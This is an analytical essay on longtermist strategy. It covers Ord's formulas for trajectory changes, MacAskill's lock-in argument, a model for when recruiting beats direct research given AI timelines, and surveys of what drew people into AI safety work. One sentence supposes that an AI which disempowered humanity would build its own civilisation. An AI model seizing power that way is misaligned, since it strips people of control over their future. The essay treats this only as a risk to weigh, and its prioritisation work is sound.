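A project can improve the long-run path in different ways, and Ord works out the mathematics of some simple ones in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. On his curve of value over time, v̄ is again the average height and τ the length. The height today is v₀, and the height at the end is v_τ.

An advancement shifts the future part of the curve earlier by δt, so humanity reaches each stage sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve by a factor g. If g is 1.01, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain lifts the curve by a fixed amount δv at every later time, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a factor h.

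The example in the table uses invented numbers: a value of 1 unit per century today, an average of 10, a final level of 12, and a future of 1,000 centuries.

| Change | Added value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, end date fixed | (v_τ − v₀) × δt | +0.11 |
| Advancement of one year, end date also moves | −v₀ × δt | −0.01 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end date fixed | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × τ | about +20 |
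| Speed-up of 1%, end date also moves | −v̄ × (1 − 1/g) × τ | about −99 |
| Gain of 0.1 units per century | δv × τ | +100 |
| Enhancement of 1% | (h − 1) × v̄ × τ | +100 |

A one-year advancement is worth so little because humanity skips a year at today's level and, if the end date is fixed, gets one extra year at the final level. Its value doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. The end date would be fixed if, for example, humanity ended when the sun burned out. If humanity instead destroys itself with a technology it invents, faster progress brings that day forward too, so humanity loses the skipped year and gains nothing, unless it also skips some of the risk it would have faced in that year.

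In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that this uncertainty undermines the case for advancing progress in general. He suggests either finding out how progress and extinction are connected or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

Reducing existential risk behaves like an enhancement in this scheme. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, so it is worth the same as an enhancement of 1.25%. The same reasoning gives MacAskill's arithmetic. Survival work can multiply the total by at most 1.25, by raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100%, while raising the future from 10% of the best feasible value to all of it multiplies the total by 10.

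Advancements compare badly with both. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million, which Ord thinks is much easier to achieve.

The formulas assume that a change is permanent, but most improvements would have happened anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery usually makes it before somebody else would have, so she brings the benefit forward without adding anything lasting. For example, people invented agriculture independently in at least five places. A true enhancement must be something that would never have happened otherwise. Extinction passes this test by definition, but Ord regards the test as a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. He thinks the best candidates are changes made before some feature of society becomes fixed, such as an improvement in the values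 that will guide humanity from then on.

### Why an effect might last

The same worry appears in the debate as the claim that effects wash out. In the symposium, Mogensen put to MacAskill that extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo changes to values and institutions, so the case for better futures seems to need some event that locks those changes in.

MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but thinks the causes of that flux may soon disappear. Rulers have died, failed to control what their successors believed, and lost power to rivals or because of inventions they hadn't foreseen. Advanced AI could remove these causes. A world government that wanted its constitution to last could train an AI system to understand and enforce it, give that system control over the police and the army, and store copies in many places. If a later version seemed to have drifted,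 the government could reload the original and check. Leaders might also stop ageing or choose the values of the beings who come after them.

This could happen without a single power ruling the world. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely. How people divide up space would then shape everything afterwards.

Control could also build up gradually. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure its power for the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

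He uses "lock-in" for events that sharply reduce the uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, even if the feature itself keeps changing. His argument relies on the broader idea of persistent path dependence: an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably changes how good that future is. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. In the symposium he said lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he added that he hadn't thought about it much.

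Neither man gave a calculation, and it is hard to see what a good one would look like. MacAskill has a better argument against people who work on AI takeover but believe that the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks preventing this matters in the long run must believe that an event this century can predictably affect how good later civilisation is, as well as whether it exists. They then have no obvious reason to rule out the same for other events, such as one country becoming dominant. The argument is much weaker against someone who works only on pandemics.

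The argument also leaves a gap between present projects and the lock-in they are meant to affect. Few people today will write an AI constitution or allocate the stars. MacAskill expects most present work to affect a lock-in indirectly, like a shot in billiards. A paper on the rights of digital minds might influence a company's policy, which influences a law, which is in force when the permanent rules are written. The chance that the effect survives falls with each step.

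### Unpredictable effects and weak levers

A lasting effect could still be a bad one. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued during the debate week that most interventions plausibly do good in some futures and harm in others, and that we are unlikely to know which futures are more probable. In Ord's table, for example, the same speed-up is worth +20 or −99 depending on how humanity ends.

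MacAskill's figures leave some room for this uncertainty, because a one-point rise in F is worth eight times a one-point rise in S. But if a project has a 55% chance of raising F by one point and a 45% chance of lowering it by one point, the expected gain is only a tenth of a point, worth 0.8 times a one-point rise in S. If the effect also has only a 50% chance of lasting, that falls to 0.4. Even if the effect were certain to last, breaking even would require predicting its direction correctly about 56% of the time, which may be difficult when the outcome lies centuries away.

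This comparison is too generous to survival work because it assumes that such work never backfires. Habryka, for example, suspects that ideas from AI alignment helped to start the leading AI companies. Still, someone trying to prevent an engineered pandemic has a fairly good idea of what success would be.

When it is unclear whether an action would make the long-term future better or worse, one response is to choose actions that keep options open, such as temporary agreements, so that wiser people can decide later. These actions could still do harm, because delay can favour whoever uses the extra time to gain power, but choosing them requires less knowledge of what the best future looks like.

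John gave Davidmanheim a bolder reply. He argued that if people can build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, those agents could determine what happens across the reachable universe, and whoever sets their goals can predictably affect the future. Derek Shiller, another participant, argued more generally that technology should help people design self-perpetuating institutions. Davidmanheim answered that giving AI agents understandable goals is simply AI alignment, which most people would class with preventing existential risk. He was right that John's reply doesn't support a separate field of trajectory work, but alignment is already largely trajectory work under the definition of trajectory change used here.

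Another reader, NickLaing, listed movements that had deliberately improved the future, including those for the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage. He noted that their members had mostly fought for concrete changes in the laws and customs of their own time. The list is good evidence that organised people can change societies for the better, but it doesn't show whether those changes will still matter in ten thousand years or whether they would have happened later anyway.

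Davidmanheim's remaining objection was that survival work has clearer points of leverage, such as biosecurity, while no single intervention controls "future value". MacAskill and Trammell concede much of this. A company or a foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for lamps that kill airborne germs without anyone's permission. Improving the rules for space or the rights of AI systems usually takes regulation, often by several governments, and some of the best policies may go against the interests of people alive today. Much more capable AI systems may also handle the problems that arise late, such as how to divide distant stars, which would make early work on them irrelevant.

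They think trajectory change is neglected enough to make up for this. Most people don't want to die, so they will demand protection from catastrophe once they see the danger. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that the country would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of everyone in it dying by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone cares that much about how distant stars are used. Tremlett and another reader objected that the $10 million figure is meant for choosing between small safety measures and can't be used to value avoiding extinction. The broader point, that people care more about survival than about the quality of the far future, doesn't depend on the figure.

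MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they treat these differences as roughly cancelling out. They put its scale at about 100 times that of survival, so multiplying the three factors gives flourishing about a 100-fold advantage. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark", so they seem to trust the product less than the individual estimates. With their lowest figure for scale and their least favourable guesses for the other two factors, the product is 1.9 × 10 × 0.01, or about 0.2, which favours survival. They say that if the case for flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability.

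MacAskill and Trammell find the historical reply most persuasive. About a decade ago, work on AI takeover also looked hopeless, and they were sceptical themselves. There was almost nowhere to work or donate outside the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. Research then clarified what might help, new organisations absorbed people and money, and dozens of groups now work on the problem. MacAskill and Trammell expect work on better futures to develop the same way, starting with small present-day versions of the large questions, such as who owns the minerals on an asteroid.

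This is one success, or two counting biosecurity, and they chose it knowing how it had turned out. A fair test would include the causes that looked equally hopeless and stayed that way. The growth they describe is also in organisations and job openings, which are easier to produce than a reduction in risk. That growth took years, and they accept that the comparison looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

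### What the standard recommends

MacAskill's argument compares two aims, survival and flourishing, rather than two ways of choosing projects. Someone could accept every step and still doubt that she can estimate a project's effect on flourishing well enough to choose by it. If she can, she can rank a treaty, a paper and a fellowship by the same standard. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes focusing on "grand challenges", where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

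At present, this standard often favours research or recruitment. Forethought's supplement says that the most important work on better futures right now is to make the area more tractable, through fundamental research or by founding organisations. It adds that early work in an area that looks intractable can be field-building, and that this is arguably still the main way current AI safety work does good. It advises many people to spend the next few years acquiring skills or money instead, and others to stay in the better-developed work on existential risk if it suits them.

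Making trajectory change the main objective may affect which subjects people work on more than which methods they use. A participant in the symposium asked what people would do differently if improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction. OscarD, a regular contributor, found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. Much of the work on wisely handling the arrival of advanced AI serves both aims. He did think that research on the sentience and rights of digital minds would look better, and that work on asteroids and supervolcanoes would look worse.

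The standard can favour even the purest research, because a theoretical result can change where money should go. The philosopher was choosing between a treaty clause and a paper on whether civilisations converge on similar values. Suppose her paper gave good reason to believe that surviving civilisations usually end up near the best feasible future, raising the estimate of F from 10% to 90%. With S at 80%, the ratio would fall from 36 to about 0.4, and a funder who had been dividing money between survival and flourishing should move most of it to survival. A trajectory-first funder might therefore pay for the paper before the treaty clause, provided that somebody would act on the answer.

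## When recruiting others is worth more than direct work

A researcher who has settled on a subject can spend the next year working on it herself or recruiting others to work on it. If she recruits, she gives up a year of her own research, which is worthwhile only if the recruits turn out well and start before the decisions they hope to influence are made. The better choice therefore depends on how much time is left as well as on how persuasive she is.

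### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the simplest version of the case in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Suppose you can either spend a little time on direct work, meaning work on the problem itself, or use that time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of her life. The second is probably better, because it adds a whole career to your own and so almost doubles your lifetime impact.

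Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people who are as able as you are. If you are one of only three people who could write a certain paper, more is lost when you spend a year recruiting than when someone an employer could easily replace does. Bergal thinks deliberate efforts often change careers, based mainly on her team's surveys and people's accounts of their own careers. The argument also assumes that the friend wouldn't have joined anyway and will stay.

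In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical AI safety and grants for capacity building, and she moved entirely to capacity building because she thought that team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical safety look significantly better than they did then, though she still considers capacity building massively underrated. But she was comparing two kinds of grantmaking, and a grantmaker who moves to capacity building doesn't give up research of her own.

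If everyone followed the multiplier argument, nobody would do the direct work that gives recruiting all its value. The argument can therefore only be about what the next person should do, given what everyone else is doing. It is stronger in a field with forty researchers and two recruiters than in one with the numbers reversed, where newcomers would have hardly any results to read or researchers to supervise them.

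Recruits can also end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. In the comments on Bergal's post, someone from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, wrote that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in AI capabilities. The commenter guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought a figure of 10 was also reasonable. On either guess, the programme does far more good than harm. But any such estimate has to include the time that other safety researchers lose when AI progress speeds up. If one recruit shortened the time available by a single day, a field of 1,000 people would lose nearly three person-years of work.

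### Why growth pays early and targeted work pays late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when each kind of work does the most good. He argued that the further away a risk is, the less clearly we can see it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then find that another risk was larger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the problem clearly. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is therefore worth more the later it is done.

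Three kinds of work are exceptions. Course setting means finding that a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which helps more the earlier it happens. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill, influence or organisation that need little upkeep. The third is growth. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Growth slows once the easiest people to reach have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

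Ord also gave a reason to start some targeted research early. Some projects have stages that people must complete in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people near the end can't make up for a late start. He was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that growth or course setting done early is worth ten times as much. These rough judgements assume a long wait, because he relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He recommended concentrating on growth, self-improvement and course setting in the decade to 2024, and on specific risks in the decades after that. Someone who accepts his reasoning but expects human-level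 AI in 2028 should now favour work on specific risks.

Macrostrategy research, which examines which issues matter most, is course setting rather than targeted work, and Ord put his own paper in that category. A macrostrategy researcher who is thinking of recruiting is therefore often choosing between two activities that are both worth more when done early. If she writes a paper that makes everyone's work in a field of fifty people 5% more valuable for a year, she adds the equivalent of 2.5 researcher-years, compared with only 0.25 in a field of five. A larger field gains more from good direction, which also raises the value of each new recruit. Few papers improve a whole field by 5%, and the case for doing the others early is weaker.

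Ord also allowed for some early research on specific risks, because it can show whether a risk is credible and give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. He also thought a movement that stayed abstract for too long would be extremely hard to sustain. This is close to the research-first argument, but Ord would have people do the research for the sake of these effects, so they would have to estimate the effects.

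### A break-even deadline

The factors in the earlier formula for a single paper also apply to a year of deliberate recruiting, but a deadline now limits how long the recruits can contribute:

value of a year of recruiting = n × c × p × (T − d)

Here n is the number of people who join, c is the counterfactual share, p is their productivity relative to the recruiter's, and d is the number of years before they start useful work. T is the number of years until the deadline, after which more work makes no difference. A year of the recruiter's direct work is worth 1.

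Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of recruiting brings in 1.5 people (n) who start after two years (d), with a counterfactual share of 0.5 (c) and a relative productivity of 0.8 (p). If the deadline is T years away, recruiting is then worth 0.6 × (T − 2) years of direct work, which is 0.6 years for a deadline three years away and 4.8 for one ten years away. Recruiting beats direct work when T is greater than d + 1/(n × c × p), or about 3.7 years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

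| Change to the example | Break-even deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 years |
| Recruits start after 6 months | 2.2 years |
| Recruits start after 6 years | 7.7 years |
| Counterfactual share of 0.9 | 2.9 years |
| Counterfactual share of 0.1 | 10.3 years |
| 3 people join | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 people join | 7.0 years |
| Recruits as productive as the recruiter | 3.3 years |
| Recruits 30% as productive | 6.4 years |

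The counterfactual share affects the result most, and people know little about it. The 0.1 in the table is what 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses. Close to the deadline, however, the delay matters more. If recruits need two years before they can contribute and only eighteen months remain, their number and ability make no difference.

The formula also assumes that recruits stay until the deadline. If they leave after an average of eighteen months, a year of recruiting is worth at most 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 years of direct work, so direct work is worth more however distant the deadline is.

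The nearsightedness Ord describes has a smaller effect. If work becomes 20% more valuable each year because people can see the problem better, the break-even deadline falls from 3.7 years to 3.1. If work instead loses 20% of its value each year because others settle the important questions first, the deadline rises to 5.3 years.

### How much time the forecasts leave

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one of the earliest careful forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November 2026, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

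Their largest piece of evidence was a report by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved his median date for a lesser milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

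Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares an earlier forecast by the same team with a much later one. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

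Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because AI could take over AI research before it could do most office work. But Lifland and his colleagues expect the broader milestone soon too, so most of the disagreement is real. The LEAP panel also answered months before METR's report. Lee notes that another prominent prediction, "AGI 2027" in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, comes with no definition of AGI, so nobody can use it as a deadline.

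Most other recent forecasts are nearer the early end. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in Pariser's *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026) that "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that he expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg then raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported in November.

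Recent results also give some reason to distrust the late dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But eighteen months is a short test, and people who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right that the last obstacles will take decades.

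If the deadline is the end of 2027, about a year away, recruits in the main example would not start contributing in time. Even recruits who became useful within six months would be worth only 0.3, against 1 for direct work. If the deadline is 2050, recruiting is worth about 12.6, and it is still worth more than direct work with a counterfactual share of 0.1. The choice is closest for forecasts like Hassabis's. With a deadline three years away, recruits who take two years to become useful are worth 0.6, but those who take six months are worth 1.5.

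Short timelines may therefore change whom to recruit more than whether to recruit. When a reader asked about timelines, Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. She accepted that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students. Another commenter on her post knew two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. People like them bring skills that would take a student years to acquire, but they give up work that was already useful.

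Someone unsure of the deadline can average over several forecasts. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is one year away and a 40% chance that it is ten years away. With the original inputs, recruiting is worth nothing in the first case and 4.8 in the second, for an average of 1.9. Recruiting therefore beats direct work, even though she thinks it will probably achieve nothing.

That result assumes a year of work is worth the same in both cases. If AI arrives late, the field may be much larger by then and each person's contribution less important. If work is worth a fifth as much in the ten-year case, recruiting averages about 0.4 and direct work about 0.7, so direct work is worth more. *Quickly, There's No Time* says its author has seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. If that future is nearly hopeless, people should give more weight to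 later ones, which could favor recruiting.

People have made both arguments. A commenter on *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* asked why those worried about short timelines weren't trying to move people from community building into alignment work. The EA Forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people should also prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years, since it isn't very likely to come very soon. A field can do both by giving the two tasks to different people, but doing both is harder for one researcher with only one year.

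The deadline can also move. Lifland and his colleagues based their forecast on the assumption that nobody slows AI down much, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A one-year pause would give a field of fifty people another fifty researcher-years. If we count only those researcher-years, someone with a 2% chance of bringing about the pause would do as much good by working for it as by doing a year of research. A pause would also give recruits time to start.

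### When AI systems do the research

So far, the deadline has meant the date after which no work matters. If AI takes over research before then, researchers might stop being useful while important decisions are still open. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* guessed that about half the people who start in AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to people at the earliest stages in capacity building.

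Another commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand the situation or from building tools that might help governments and companies cooperate. The first commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but thought weak researchers would still struggle to get started, because mentors gain little from working with someone less useful than an AI system.

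People who choose the questions could become more valuable as research takes less human labor. Suppose AI systems do as much research for one senior person as twenty assistants would. If she chooses questions that are 5% more valuable, she adds the equivalent of one researcher-year every year, compared with a twentieth of a researcher-year for someone working alone.

Someone also has to judge the results. Inc. Russia reported that on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's Claude model. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets software check each step, and within a week a specialist at MIT had completed a series of successful independent technical checks. Mathematicians still have to make sense of the result. Macrostrategy has nothing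 like Lean, so although an AI system could produce a hundred plausible essays on whether civilisations converge on good values, people would have to decide which to believe.

However, AI may learn to choose questions too. Lifland and his colleagues base one of their forecasts on "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments and directions. In the median run of their model, AI matches a typical researcher's taste by September 2026. Their white-collar milestone would include setting priorities for a field. Macrostrategy may offer little protection, because it doesn't require laboratory experiments, which would slow an AI system down.

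People will probably keep the authority to make decisions for longer than they keep doing the research. A government can use an AI system's advice and still require a minister to sign the treaty. But a student who joins the field today may need twenty years to become a minister, so on a short deadline, informing people who already hold such positions makes more sense. Macrostrategy researchers can do that only if they have earned those people's trust, which takes time.

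The demand for senior judgement is also a reason to keep training juniors. People usually learn to judge research by doing it, often badly at first. If the field stops taking beginners because it expects AI to replace them in 2028, but that doesn't happen until 2045, the field will have few experienced people left to direct the AI or notice its mistakes.

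## Surveys of what brought people into the work

A researcher deciding whether to recruit needs to know how many people would have joined the field anyway. Nobody can observe that directly, but funders have asked people already in the field what led them to it. Coefficient Giving ran such surveys in 2020 and 2023. Both covered people who were working on global catastrophic risks or were likely to, and only some of these people worked on macrostrategy.

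### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers. Some worked at AI companies or at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and others were promising people early in their careers. Bergal published the main results in 2026.

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
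| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global conferences, including local ones | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety research group | 9 | 3% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
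| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford | 5 | 2% |

The shares can't be added, because each person could name four influences and may appear in several rows. Bergal's full list has seven entries for an author's writing or a blog, with 106 mentions in total. The share of respondents who named a writer could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who named any of the other six also named Yudkowsky, to 32%, if nobody named more than one of the seven. Some entries are also part of others. Seven of the nine people who named Redwood meant its machine learning training camps, and only two meant the group's other work.

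The ranking depends on how the team sorted the answers. "University groups" combines many groups, while each writer has a separate row. If the writers were combined too, they would have 106 mentions to the university groups' 82, though possibly from fewer people. The survey therefore doesn't show that student groups bring in more people than writing does.

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. 80,000 Hours reports this as "over 60%" and cites it as a sign that field-building works. Bergal warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building. Respondents may also have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking.

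The first problem alone could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the respondents came through funded programmes and that 90% of those people named one. The overall figure would be 60% even if only 40% of the other respondents named one. Bergal's team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the 60% is uncorrected. That figure also includes people who valued a programme but would have ended up in the same job without it.

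The survey answers mostly describe what happened between 2020 and 2022. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism in those years, and that newcomers now more often come across the subject directly. Students who already read about AI risk in the news may need a group less than earlier students did, or they may need one just as much to find out that people work on the problem.

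### What the 2020 survey adds

The earlier survey had fewer respondents, but much more of its method is public. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited 242 people, offered each $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and got 217 replies. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity had recommended most of these people as having unusually valuable careers. Some of those advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about.

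*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) comes closer to macrostrategy. It placed some respondents in a category for macrostrategy and similar research, and others in one for theoretical global priorities research. Most of those in the macrostrategy category were connected with the Future of Humanity Institute or Open Philanthropy. In the whole sample, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

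Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, then rated 34 named organisations, authors and meeting places. Comparing the two sets of answers gives some idea of how much the wording mattered. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they didn't. Its staff, who ran the survey and could see who had written each answer, advised readers mostly to ignore its high ranking. Student and local groups ranked higher without prompting (first or joint first) than with it (fourth or seventh).

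The 2023 figures come from an unprompted question, so they probably overstate the funder's influence less than answers chosen from a list would have. People's memories are still unreliable. In a sample of 50 respondents from 2020, about 20% named one organisation, work or group among the most important factors in their lives but then preferred a different one when choosing from the list.

The 217 respondents named 867 top factors. About 38% of these were specific people, organisations, works or meeting places, and the rest included things like a supportive family or an open mind. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, divided the 38% into roughly 40% organisations, 30% specific people, 15% books, blogs and other content, and 10% groups and discussion forums. Content therefore made up about 6% of all top factors (0.38 × 0.15), and direct contact with specific people about twice that.

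Rose considers it a big limitation that the survey mostly captured success stories. If two programmes each produced ten respondents, one from 20 participants and the other from 2,000, they would look the same in these results, even if the second had bored or annoyed most of its participants. The results also wouldn't show whether a paper had put off a hundred able readers.

Most of the effects reported in 2020 happened between 2015 and 2018, because newcomers usually took two to four years to become known to the advisers. The two surveys therefore describe different periods, and student groups, 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's writing did well in both. This makes the ranking less likely to reflect a few unusual years, but the surveys still share biases because the same funder ran both, mostly among people it knew.

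### Several causes for one career

Bergal also collected nine career stories. She chose them herself and says they are to some extent cherry-picked, but unlike the percentages, they show how influences combine.

Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He then studied machine learning so that he could work on AI safety. A personal grant later removed his worry that the work was financially irresponsible, and in early 2023 he joined MATS, where he developed a research agenda and found colleagues. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

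Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received Ord's *The Precipice* as a first-year student at Harvard and joined a handful of people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk. Older students pushed him to apply for things, including one of Redwood's camps. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, was helping run a student group in Queensland when *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk. He says the group influenced him most, followed by the book.

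Asking what fraction of Wu's career is due to the book makes little sense. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a student has a 5% chance of entering the field unaided, a 10% chance with either a book or a group, and a 40% chance with both. Removing either one from the pair lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, yet together they add only 35, so their counterfactual shares overlap. The book also raises the chance by six times as many points at a university that has a group as at one that doesn't (30 against 5), so the recruiting power of a piece of research depends partly on other people's work.

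Personal contact was common at the beginning too. Open Philanthropy found in 2020 that, in 36% of cases, someone the respondent knew had played some part in their first encounter with these ideas. No one had introduced more than two respondents, so this recruitment did not depend on a few gifted recruiters.

Some influences only made a career start sooner. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, guesses that friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier, although this led to her next step, a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have entered the field without the grant and fellowship that helped him, but more slowly. Both could truthfully list these influences in their top four. But in the earlier formula for a year of recruiting, starting a ten-year career six months sooner gives a counterfactual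 share of only 0.05.

### Essays, events and two ways to get more research

Bergal thinks the effects of content are heavy-tailed, with a few writers having had enormous influence, and that most people who write something should expect it to reach hardly anyone. In her experience, programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, which makes them a safer bet for most people. She speculates that meeting others at the same stage makes a career change feel like a real possibility to someone who had previously engaged only online.

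The 2020 results understate the heavy tail, because the survey listed only influences that people already knew. Adding the thousands of essays that nobody remembered would have made the distribution far more unequal. Among the 34 influences listed, the best scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Rose and his colleagues had thought that a few efforts might have had over 100 times as much impact as the others.

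Respondents also credited some student groups much more than others. They mentioned 66 local, university and other groups, and Rose found that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points. These groups were older than many of the others and drew on students whom employers already wanted. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the group they praised, so they partly valued the experience of being in charge.

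Bergal's practical advice may still be right, because even a mediocre retreat puts twenty students in a room with people who do the work, while a mediocre essay may have no readers. But her evidence comes mainly from people an event helped, and the surveys can't show how many retreats changed nobody's plans.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, described Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for increasing the amount of technical safety research. Redwood employs researchers and publishes their work, while MATS spends a few months matching newcomers with experienced mentors. Shlegeris thought it very unclear which had done better, but he called MATS "at the very least competitive" and said that any rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on it early had failed badly.

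He gave no figures, though as head of the other organisation he has little reason to flatter MATS. Redwood got nine mentions in the survey and MATS got six, which doesn't settle the matter either. The two are hard to separate in any case. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a student group's retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. MATS would have few good mentors without research groups, and Redwood might never have hired Kaufman if MATS hadn't existed. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also thinks the two kinds of work complement each other and that researchers should spend more time on capacity building.

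### Where trainees go

Follow-ups of training programmes start with everyone who took part, so they can include people who left the field. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

The alumni who didn't reply could change this figure a good deal. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom some 56 said they were doing alignment work. The true share is 36% if none of the nonrespondents were doing such work and 90% if all of them were. Only one respondent reported working on AI capabilities, far fewer than the one-to-eight ratio a MATS commenter gave in reply to Bergal would suggest. Either that ratio covers later groups and uses a broader definition, or people working on capabilities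 were less inclined to answer.

MATS also asked respondents what the programme had changed. 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though the "possibly" answers are weak evidence of an effect. The founders of Timaeus, another research group, thought that something like their agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. One person said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

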